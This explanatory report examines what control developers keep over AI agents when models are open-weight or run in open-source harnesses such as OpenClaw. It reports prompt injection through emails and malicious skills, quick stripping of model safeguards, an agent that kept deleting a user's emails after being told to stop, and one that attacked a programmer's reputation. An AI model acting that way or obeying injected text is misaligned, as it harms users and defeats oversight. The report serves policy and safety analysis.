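# Open-weight models, open-source agent frameworks and what they leave of developer control over AI autonomy

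## What can a developer control in a hosted agent, and what ends when the weights are published?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. It may run code, edit files, fill in forms or answer messages. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies sell agents whose models stay on company servers. Many people instead run free agent programs on their own computers, and some of them use models that the developer (the organisation that trained the model) has put online for anyone to copy. Where the model runs and whose agent program uses it mostly determine who decides how far the agent may go before it needs a person's approval.

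### Weights, and what "open" means

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can use only through an app, then models that other people's programs can call through an application programming interface (API), then models that customers can also train further through an API without holding the weights. At the next step the company publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with R1. The last steps add the training data and code, with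 or without restrictions on their use.

An open-weight model is a model with downloadable weights. Such models are often called open source, mostly wrongly, because their developers usually keep the training code and data private, and open-source licences normally place few restrictions on users. Llama, for example, has a restrictive licence, and Meta publishes only the code for running the model. This difference matters a lot for research but much less for control over agents, because people don't need the original training data to put a model into an agent or train it further on their own data. Control depends on whether people can reach the model only through a company's servers, which makes it a hosted model, or have the weights on their own disks.

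### The layers of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a schedule. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, tracks its state and resumes work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under, and counts the tools and the environment separately. The wider sense suits open-source agents better, since they tend to bundle all these parts in one download.

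In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the photographs and plans the steps. The harness may require the user's confirmation before submitting a claim. Permissions determine whether the agent can open the expense system and whether it keeps that access. Another company may run the expense system under its own terms, and all the software runs on hardware that someone owns or rents. A person or company could stop the agent at any of these layers, but a single party seldom controls them all.

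An agent's autonomy is how much it does, and for how long, without a person's approval. It is separate from capability, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) equates with performance on benchmarks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures autonomy by what the user still has to do. Its five levels run from operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help, to observer, who watches. The approver is one level below the observer, and the agent needs the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past.

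The same model can work at several of these levels. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The typical uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. The company concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce an agent's autonomy. If so, a developer that shapes only the model has only partial influence over how autonomously the agent works.

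### The developer's means of control, one by one

A developer's first means of control is training. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. There is some evidence that this works. Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The weights store what training produced, so a downloaded copy starts out with the same habits, but its new owner can train it further and remove the caution.

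Default settings are part of the harness. Claude Code, for example, requires manual approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. A developer that publishes weights can also publish recommended instructions or a complete harness, but nobody has to use either, so the developer can only recommend defaults.

Developers can also control approval prompts, the points at which an agent stops and waits for the user's permission. Practice varies by harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the coding tool Cline stops at every sensitive action, while OpenAI's Codex CLI offers graded permission modes. Even developers who control the harness do not always give users effective oversight. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and in five, users cannot easily intervene once a task is under way.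 *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they tend either to interrupt the user constantly or to rely on opaque mechanisms that give the user little say. A developer loses control of approval prompts when the user switches to someone else's harness, which can happen without the weights being published, while the model still runs on the developer's servers.

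Usage monitoring, by contrast, depends on where the model runs. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. This let Anthropic discover that people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and then ban and report the accounts, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, but for agents that other people build on its API, it analyses single tool calls (such as a request to run a command or send an email) and cannot reliably join them into sessions. It also could not tell whether the financial trades it saw Claude ordering were real. A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot monitor its use at all. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical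 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count the lack of central monitoring among the main reasons open-weight models are hard to manage.

A rate limit caps how much a customer may use the model in a given time, so it also limits the autonomy of an agent that works through the night. Even a busy person rarely types more than a few hundred prompts a day, but a coding agent working alone can make thousands of requests. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) mentions five-hour session caps that Anthropic introduced for peak periods. The developer cannot cap use of a downloaded copy, which is limited only by the owner's hardware, though that limit can be severe. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in all, although small models derived from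 DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

A developer can roll back an update to a hosted model, but it cannot do this for copies of a model that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish corrected weights, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt them.

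The developer of a hosted product can change its behavior remotely, and users sometimes object. In October 2026 Anthropic remotely added two sentences to the instructions that Claude Code gives its model, telling the model not to recreate existing video games. Users reported that no local setting would switch this off, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games*. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, relayed developers' complaints that the tool also blocked commissioned work.

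A developer can enforce an account ban only if users need an account to run the model. According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), the version of Anthropic's usage policy due to take effect on 12 November 2026 binds API customers, users of cloud platforms and clients of authorised resellers as well as people who use the company's own apps. The report adds that Anthropic reserves the right to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off offenders. Where agents work with hardware, the policy also requires a qualified person to watch their autonomous actions and stop them if needed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. A licence on open weights can contain similar demands, but a licensor that cannot see who runs the model will rarely learn of a breach, and has no service to cut off when it does.

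A developer's bluntest control over a hosted model is to retire it for everybody at once. After the weights are published, a weak version of this control remains, because platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but it does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

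### Four ways to put an agent together

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list similar levers and conclude that once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses each lever "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes a model may still run it as a service and keep all its levers there. A model that never leaves the company's servers can also work inside a harness the company did not write. These possibilities give the four combinations below.

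| Means of control | Hosted model in the developer's own product | Hosted model in an open-source harness | Open weights in a product the developer runs | Open weights in an open-source harness on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lasts until someone alters the copy |
| Default settings | Kept | Lost | Kept inside the product | Lost |
| Approval prompts | Kept | Lost | Kept inside the product | Lost |
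| Usage monitoring | Whole sessions | Single requests | Whole sessions, inside the product | Lost |
| Rate limits | Kept | Kept | Kept inside the product | Lost |
| Updates | Model and product | Model only | Model and product | On offer, but nobody has to install them |
| Account bans | Kept | Kept | Kept, but the user can download the model | Lost |
| Withdrawal | Kept | Kept | The product ends, the file remains | Lost |

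OpenClaw is a public example of a hosted model running in an open-source harness. The free harness, by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, connects a model to tools and messaging apps, and early in 2026 many of its users ran it day and night on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that Anthropic changed a setting on its servers, which abruptly stopped OpenClaw and several other outside harnesses from working, and then rewrote its terms to match in February. On 4 April the company formally ended the use of flat-rate plans in OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that a single busy instance could consume the equivalent of $1,000 to $5,000 a day at API prices, against a subscription of $200 a month.

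Six days later Anthropic suspended Steinberger's own account for a few hours over "suspicious activity" (Speak, *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*, 2026). In May it announced that outside harnesses could come back on a separate credit meter (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). In June it suspended that plan two hours after announcing its start.

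So a company that had written none of OpenClaw's code could switch it off, charge for its use, readmit it and reverse its decisions, all from its own servers. An open harness alone does not free an agent from the model's developer, and running the harness in a sealed-off virtual machine at home does not either. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) describes such a set-up and notes that using a hosted model still sends the user's prompts and context to its provider.

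The episode is weaker evidence that developers use these levers to restrain autonomy. Anthropic's stated reason was computing capacity. The change raised the price of unattended operation, meaning work that an agent starts and continues while nobody watches, but anybody willing to pay API rates could still keep an agent running around the clock. OpenClaw also works with other models, including DeepSeek's, whose weights are public, so users whom Anthropic priced out could switch to one of those.

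Customers' ability to leave and run the model themselves also weakens the third arrangement in the table, where a developer publishes weights and runs a product on the same model. Inside the product, the developer can do everything Anthropic can do in Claude Code, but its control over customers depends on how much money and effort it would take them to leave. For a large model, both are considerable. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips for running DeepSeek's v3 cost at least $256,000. Most people will prefer the service, but the users a developer would most like to ban presumably have the strongest reason to leave it.

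All means of control after release disappear together only when someone runs open weights in an open harness on a private machine. The effects of the developer's training remain unless the machine's owner removes them. In a common intermediate case, the user rents the open-weight model from an inference host, a company that runs such models on its own servers and sells access. The host, but not the developer, can then monitor use, set rate limits and ban users.

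### Where control could go instead

One response is that if the developer has lost control of the agent, governance must shift to those who still have some: the deployer, who starts the agent and chooses its permissions, the online services where it needs accounts, or the companies that make and own the chips. The layered structure of agents supports this view. Anthropic notes that most policy discussion centres on the model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, tools and environment. Solaiman and colleagues argue that publication alone does little to settle who can really use a model, since that also takes hardware, skill and a decent interface. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 that asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging their "real and distinct risks".

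Toh and Jain instead see the release decision as the main point of control. Under their scheme, models of modest capability stay open to all, but the most capable are never downloadable, and regulators rather than developers decide who may use them. They argue that once a model is published, the question becomes whether anyone can still control what thousands of strangers turn it into, rather than whether the model itself is safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the July letter and disputed its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. CBS News quotes him as calling the opposite "at least as likely". Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and NVIDIA sells chips for running both open and hosted ones.

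Moving control downstream achieves little unless a deployer, service or chip owner can notice and stop an agent on a private machine whose owner wants it to keep running. There is also little gain in withholding weights if another developer publishes a model that is nearly as good. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

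## How does an open-source harness let a model act unattended?

A language model does nothing between requests, so an agent can work overnight only if its harness keeps running, sends the model new requests and carries out the commands the model returns. Whoever configures the harness also decides when it waits for a person. OpenClaw, the harness that Anthropic cut off from its flat-rate plans, is a good example because it is very popular and its maintainers have documented their choices in detail.

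### From weekend project to foundation

Raymond's *OpenClaw創設者がOpenAIに参加、次世代AIエージェント開発へ* (2026) reports that Steinberger released the program in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude, so he renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of the project's security problems, reports that he admitted building it within weeks by having AI write the code, with little testing or thought for security.

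AutoGPT, a program from 2023, had already given a model internet access and let it write code with little supervision. Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, recalls that it got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large API bills, and that people had mostly forgotten it by the end of that year. He found OpenClaw "eerily similar" and expected it to last only slightly longer. That forecast now looks wrong. If the two designs are so similar, OpenClaw has probably lasted longer mainly because models have improved, though letting users talk to the agent in an ordinary messaging app must have helped too.

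Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs, according to Fortune (2026), when he announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. On his own site, steipete, he promised to move OpenClaw into a foundation. OpenClaw is now an American non-profit with paid staff, and its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. It has committed to keeping the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. The foundation claims 4.5 million new installations a week but doesn't explain how it counts them.

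OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 31 August 2026 and credits it to 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports that the maintainers consider it ready for one person or one team but not for products that serve many unrelated customers. Watt's *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (2026) announced that the software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September.

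### The parts and how they work together

The central part is the Gateway, a single program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server. It connects the user's messaging apps, the tools and the model, as United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains. Users write to their agent in WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or one of many other apps. The Gateway adds any context the model needs to the message and sends both to the model. When the reply contains a request to use a tool, the Gateway runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer.

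The context comes partly from the session, the stored record of a conversation. Models keep nothing between requests, so the Gateway must send the record with each one. Each group chat has its own session. Direct messages can share one main session, so a conversation started on a phone can continue on a laptop. However, the installation assistant now separates them by app and sender unless the user has chosen otherwise. Since version 2.0, the records are stored in a local database.

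The agent's longer-term memory consists of plain text files on the same machine. Users also describe the agent's character in such files, and the descriptions affect what it does later. *Agents Unleashed* reports that when an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, a discussion site for OpenClaw agents, some agents filled it with manifestos only because of what their owners had written in the default memory files. The agent also writes to its memory, so a note it makes can change what it does days later, even if no person has read the note.

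Two timers make unattended operation possible. The first, the heartbeat, starts the model every 30 minutes by default, even if no one has written to it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the standard prompt told the model to read a checklist file if there was one, to "Consider outstanding tasks" and to check on the user now and then during the day. OpenClaw's maintainers, not the model's developer, wrote this prompt, which encourages the model to look for work. A user who wants an agent that only responds can set the interval to zero.

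The second timer is a scheduler that starts specific jobs at set times. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it runs inside the Gateway, so jobs survive a restart and continue after the conversation that created them has ended. The agent can create jobs itself. Results can go to a chat, to another program or nowhere, and a job that sends its results nowhere can run for weeks without anyone noticing.

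The agent can use a command line (the shell), files and a web browser. Through the shell, it can do nearly everything its user can do on the machine. If the user has logged in to a shop or a bank in the browser profile the agent uses, the agent can also act in that account. The maintainers recommend a separate profile for the agent and supply one by default.

The agent gains further abilities from skills, which Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* describes as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources. Users write their own skills or download them, mostly from ClawHub, the project's public registry. If someone changes a skill's instruction file during a session, the agent follows the new version from its next turn.

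The model is the easiest part to replace. Users only have to enter the provider, the model's name and an access key in the configuration, and their files, schedules, skills and permissions stay in place. The version 2.0 installer searches the machine for existing Claude, ChatGPT or Codex logins and for models that already run locally, and tests that the chosen model responds before saving it, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). Users who want a local model get Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, by default.

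### One night's work

A bookshop owner might run OpenClaw with its default settings on the computer in her back room. At 10:30 p.m., she messages it on Telegram that if the distributor's new price list arrives overnight, it should update the stock sheet and reorder sold-out titles for up to €400.

The Gateway recognises her account because she approved it during installation, and it passes the message to the model. The model calls the scheduler to check the mailbox every hour until seven. The harness could have asked whether she wants a repeating job that outlives the conversation, but it creates the job without asking, and she goes to bed.

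At one o'clock the scheduler starts the model, which requests a shell command that reads the mailbox. This is the second point where OpenClaw could have stopped. It can send the exact command to her phone and wait for approval, but by default it runs the command at once. The price list hasn't arrived yet. By three it has, in a format the agent cannot read, so the agent installs a skill from ClawHub that supposedly converts such files. This is the third point, and probably the one where a cautious person would most want to be asked, because the skill contains a stranger's code. The fourth comes when the agent runs the skill's script and overwrites the stock sheet.

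The agent then opens the distributor's website, where she once logged in using the agent's browser, and places an order for €380. This fifth point is the only one at which money changes hands. Even at its strictest setting, OpenClaw's command approval system would not have helped, because it applies to shell commands on the machine and not to clicks in a browser. She could have disabled the agent's browser, or she could have told the agent to ask before ordering and relied on the model to comply. At seven the agent sends her a summary.

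So the harness could have asked her at five points but never did. A model trained to check before spending money might still have ended its turn with a question, which would have waited on her phone until morning. The provider of a hosted model could also have refused one of the requests, though each looks harmless. If she runs Gemma 4 on the same computer, no outside party can intervene until the order reaches the distributor.

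Users have reported real cases like this one, though their stories may not be reliable. United Nations University mentions a developer whose agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while he slept. Another user's agent sent a legal rebuttal to an insurance company without being asked.

### Which limits are on by default

OpenClaw's *Security* and *Sandboxing*, both in copies from July 2026, cover most of the settings below. The heartbeat interval comes from the January documentation.

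| Control | Default | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from strangers | The agent ignores them until the owner approves a code | Open the agent to anyone, or to nobody |
| Connections to the Gateway | Only from the same machine, with a password or token | Accept connections from a wider network |
| Approval before shell commands | Off | Ask every time, ask only about unlisted commands, or block all |
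| Sandbox for tools | Off | Switch it on for all sessions, or for all but the main one |
| Network access inside the sandbox | Off | Allow it |
| Heartbeat | Every 30 minutes | Any interval, or none |
| Agent's edits to OpenClaw's settings through the built-in tool | A short list of settings | Remove the tool |
| Blocking of dangerous code in new plugins | None built in | Add a rule of one's own |

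The default settings restrict fairly tightly who may instruct the agent but place very few limits on what it may do afterwards. The maintainers assume one trusted person per Gateway and describe running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The choice makes sense under that assumption, because the owner could have typed the same commands herself.

The agent also reads text by people other than its owner, which exposes it to prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in an email or a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The maintainers concede that written rules for the model don't solve this, and they advise users to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model. But they close reports of prompt injection as requiring no action unless the attack also bypasses a permission rule, a login or a sandbox. This is a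 reasonable way to sort bug reports, though a default installation has hardly any such barriers between the model and the shell, so an email could get the agent to run a harmful command without bypassing any of them.

In one of its approval modes, OpenClaw runs only the commands on a list. In another, it asks the user about unlisted commands, and the user can allow each one once or always. A third mode sends unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before asking a person, which suits unattended work but removes the person from most decisions. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and, where possible, to the script the command will run. If the script changes after approval, OpenClaw does not run the command.

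Few users will encounter any of this unless they look for it. The April 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running without approval as "now the default host behavior", which suggests that an earlier default was stricter. In May the default was the same, and a command that needed approval still ran if no approval screen was reachable. By June the maintainers had changed this so that such a command fails, according to *Exec approvals*. That was an improvement for people who had turned approvals on and then closed the app, but it made no difference to everyone else, because their commands didn't need approval.

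OpenClaw's setting can also override one made by the model's developer, such as Claude Code's default of manual approval. When OpenClaw runs Claude through Anthropic's own command-line program, OpenClaw's policy takes precedence. If that policy requires no approval, OpenClaw starts Claude in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A strict policy restores Claude's normal prompts, even if the user has configured Claude to skip them.

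Unlike an approval, a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's tools) works without anyone present. Once a user switches it on, commands run in a container with no access to the network or the agent's normal working folder. The maintainers describe it as a limit on the damage "when the model does something dumb", not as a perfect boundary. The Gateway and any commands the owner has exempted run outside the sandbox. The sandboxed public agent in the maintainers' example can still post messages on Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp.

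The option to sandbox every session except the main one seems to be meant for group chats. In the January documentation, the heartbeat runs in the main session. If that is still so, this option leaves the agent's self-started work outside the sandbox, even though nobody is watching that work. A full sandbox covers it too, but without a network the agent cannot install software or fetch anything from the shell.

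Anyone with operator access to the Gateway can change all these settings. The maintainers block the agent's built-in configuration tool from changing the approval rules, and they let the agent use this tool or the scheduler only in response to the owner's messages. These restrictions are probably weaker than they look, because OpenClaw keeps its settings in ordinary files, which an agent with an unrestricted shell could presumably edit without the tool.

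One of the few settings that the tool lets an agent change is which model the agent runs on. The maintainers class this as low-risk, yet they also warn that small and old models fall for injected instructions more easily, and that users should not give such models tools or untrusted mail. People who run a model at home often have hardware that can fit only a small one, so the users who depend least on any AI company may well be running the kind of model the maintainers warn about.

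Stopping a running agent can also be hard. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, reported that her agent had begun deleting her emails and carried on after she told it to stop. She lost weeks of correspondence before she shut it down, according to TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem*. Shutting down the Gateway stops the agent whatever the model does, whereas a stop command sent in chat depends on how the model interprets it.

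The maintainers' configuration for a safer installation removes the scheduler, the shell and the file tools, and blocks commands outright. That probably works, but the bookshop owner could no longer use the agent for her overnight job. OpenClaw has intermediate settings, but choosing them well takes more knowledge of shells and containers than most shopkeepers have.

### The skill registry

Skills are a convenient way to attack an agent, because the victim installs them voluntarily and the agent then follows their instructions with all its permissions. TechBullion reports that an audit of ClawHub found 824 malicious skills, about a fifth of the registry at the time. Some stole passwords, others mined cryptocurrency, and a few added the machine to a network of hijacked computers. The article promotes a paid service for running OpenClaw, so its exact numbers deserve some caution, but Xakep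 also counts malicious skills in the hundreds.

The maintainers can decide what the ClawHub registry lists, but skills from other websites never pass through it. The foundation says that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has assigned full-time maintainers to security and to ClawHub, and that OpenAI has contributed its security tool, Codex Security. Users still have to check what they install on their own machines, because OpenClaw does not block dangerous code when someone installs or updates a plugin. The owner can supply a program that accepts or rejects each plugin or skill, and the project tells everyone else to install only from sources they trust.

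The maintainers have a better record on exposed installations. Soon after OpenClaw became popular, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly examined a few dozen Gateways reachable from the internet and found eight with no protection. According to Xakep, OpenClaw trusted any connection that appeared to come from the same machine, and some users had placed a forwarding server in front of it, which made every visitor look local. OpenClaw now requires a login by default and no longer treats forwarded connections as local. Version 2.0 also blocks network installations that would leave the Gateway open without a login. O'Reilly has since become the project's security adviser, but he told Infosecurity Magazine that there is "no perfectly secure set-up, even to this date".

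### Other harnesses and company versions

OpenClaw's defaults are more permissive than they technically need to be. NanoClaw, another open-source harness, isolates the entire agent instead of single tool calls and asks for approval through messaging apps, according to a summary of Cohen's *NanoClaw V2*. OpenClaw can also send approval requests to a chat, so the two differ mainly in isolation. NanoClaw users do not have to work out which tools run inside the sandbox. This account comes from the NanoClaw project itself, and independent tests would be better evidence. The coding agent Cline is stricter still because it stops at every sensitive action, which makes it a poor fit for overnight work.

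GoClaw is a version of OpenClaw in another programming language, also under the MIT licence. Its makers advertise tighter security and full separation between customers who share an installation, which OpenClaw's maintainers expressly do not promise. GoClaw does not depend on OpenClaw's code, which shows that others can reproduce the design from scratch and set whatever limits they like.

Large companies have mostly added limits. Microsoft gave the Scout agents it built on OpenClaw their own identity and added controls for corporate customers. The Information reports that Genspark, a start-up, runs the agent on a virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud, so a bad command should damage only that computer. A company that hosts an agent this way can also monitor it and switch it off.

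Nvidia's NemoClaw uses a single command to install OpenClaw with Nvidia's open Nemotron models and OpenShell, a secure environment for the agent's tools. The agent therefore starts with better containment than in a standard installation, though the customer can replace it. But the whole package runs on the customer's own hardware, around the clock if the customer wishes, and no model provider sees the requests or can refuse them. OpenShell is now also one of three sandbox options in OpenClaw itself, so restrictions that a company adds to its own version can become available in the original.

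The commercial versions advertise more safety, which businesses pay for. Someone who wants fewer limits hardly needs a separate version, because OpenClaw provides a single command, with a preset named "yolo", that turns off approval for shell commands on the local machine.

### How much the maintainers control

Among the people between a model's developer and an agent's user, the maintainers probably have the most influence over how autonomously the agent acts. They chose the 30-minute heartbeat and its prompt, decided that commands run without approval, and can reverse these decisions in the next release. They release often; ETV Bharat mentions 106 updates in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 interrupted them. A stricter default would reach the many users who never open the settings. TechBullion attributes most of the early incidents to default configurations, unpatched copies and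 code that users had not read, and the maintainers can change at least the default configurations.

Like a developer that has published its weights, they can offer a better version but cannot make anyone install it. When researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take over a machine after one click, the project published a fix, but unpatched installations stayed vulnerable. Users can also go back to an older release, though Help Net Security notes that conversations from after the upgrade to version 2.0 do not appear in the older program. This inconvenience may keep more people on the current version than any rule would, but it will not stop someone determined to remove a limit, because the licence allows them to delete it from the code.

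OpenClaw's maintainers have not asked for more power over users. Its foundation advertises it with the words "Your agent, your machine, your rules", and a remote off switch would contradict that promise. When a volunteer programmer rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent attacked the programmer's reputation. Afterwards, the software developer Willison (2026) could only ask other users not to let their agents do the same.

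OpenAI, by contrast, has gained some influence over OpenClaw, which it does not own. It employs Steinberger, who leads a team there that improves OpenClaw and, according to the foundation, still "keeps making the calls". He decides what an OpenClaw agent may do without asking, even when the agent runs another company's model. OpenAI has promised to keep the project open and independent, and OpenClaw still supports models from OpenAI's competitors.

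## How much of the developer's training survives in someone else's agent?

When people run an open-weight model in OpenClaw on their own machines, the developer's only remaining influence is the training it gave the model. With the default settings, only a trained habit could have made the bookshop owner's agent ask before placing the €380 order.

### Three things a developer can train in

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers use far less data to teach the model how to behave, for example by rewarding the answers they prefer.

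A developer can use these stages to restrict a model in three ways. It can teach refusals, so the model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent even if it knows how. It can remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns about it. Or it can teach habits of restraint, such as asking before an irreversible step. Restraint differs from the other two because it concerns things the model is able and willing to do. An agent that asks before deleting a folder will delete it once the user says yes.

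People also change downloaded models for different reasons. A law firm might fine-tune a model, or train it further, on its own contracts without thinking about safeguards. Someone else might fine-tune the same model specifically to remove its safeguards, which researchers call tampering.

### Refusals

Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless further training brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe at release. So the law firm may end up with a less cautious model without wanting it or noticing. Some methods of shrinking a model to fit a smaller computer can also impair its safety, which can affect people who never train anything, since home users often depend on shrunken copies. It is unclear how much less cautious a typical user's model becomes.

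A model's safeguards can be deliberately removed in minutes. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models without their original safeguards. The newspaper used free software to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the article. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about chemical attacks, produced code for stealing card details and wrote stories about child sexual abuse.

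This was a demonstration on a few models, and the newspaper did not say how accurate the dangerous answers were. But it shows that safeguards can be removed quickly and with little skill. The software's author claims to have removed them from Gemma 4, the model OpenClaw offers by default for local use, within 90 minutes of its release.

Google replied that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses its open models before release and holds back those that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. That policy could protect people even if refusals don't survive, because it determines which models Meta publishes.

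Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Some train the model while simulating attacks on it, and others use "unlearning", which is meant to make a finished model forget a subject. They usually measure success by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning the model withstands, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. Standard methods of safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Researchers who design special defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best withstood only around several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Models that withstand more steps also tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

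Even a large improvement might not matter much in practice. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable training examples, and nobody knows whether collecting them is a serious obstacle. Only one person has to do this work, since everyone else can download the result.

Researchers disagree about how promising these methods are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, accept that present methods either damage useful skills or are too easy to get around, but they think it is far too early to give up on them and want developers to invest more. Casper and colleagues also want more research, but raise the possibility that post-training cannot remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough. The main question is whether a defence added late in training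 can do more than hide what the model learned earlier. Results so far suggest that it cannot, although most of these methods are only a few years old.

Developers don't seem to be trying very hard to make their training survive tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of the ten leading organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind. None mentioned training against tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what a hostile fine-tuner could achieve. Companies may do more than they report, but they have little commercial reason to pay for such work, since tamper resistance doesn't make a model more useful to most customers.

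OpenAI's approach is probably the most realistic one available. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and judged that even then it posed no "substantially" greater danger than models people already had. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI's test allowed for that, because it measured what the model could do after its refusals had failed. But the company chose the test and judged the outcome itself.

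### Knowledge left out of the training data

Leaving a subject out of the training data works better than training a model to refuse questions about it, because removing refusals only uncovers what the model already knows, while a missing subject has to be taught. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out material on entire fields of science or engineering can produce lasting safeguards. They cite filtered models that withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a training set with less than 1% of the computing power they needed to train the model, though they also threw out many harmless documents.

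The same review found that the effects of filtering do not last when the target is a simple behavioural tendency, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Filtering also works poorly for narrow scientific topics. Even for entire fields, success seems to depend on the details, since Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why some attempts work and others don't.

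Ordinary fine-tuning presumably leaves such a gap alone unless the new data covers it. A model won't learn virology from the law firm's contracts, but it might learn a good deal of it if a biology laboratory trains it on the laboratory's own papers, even if the laboratory means no harm.

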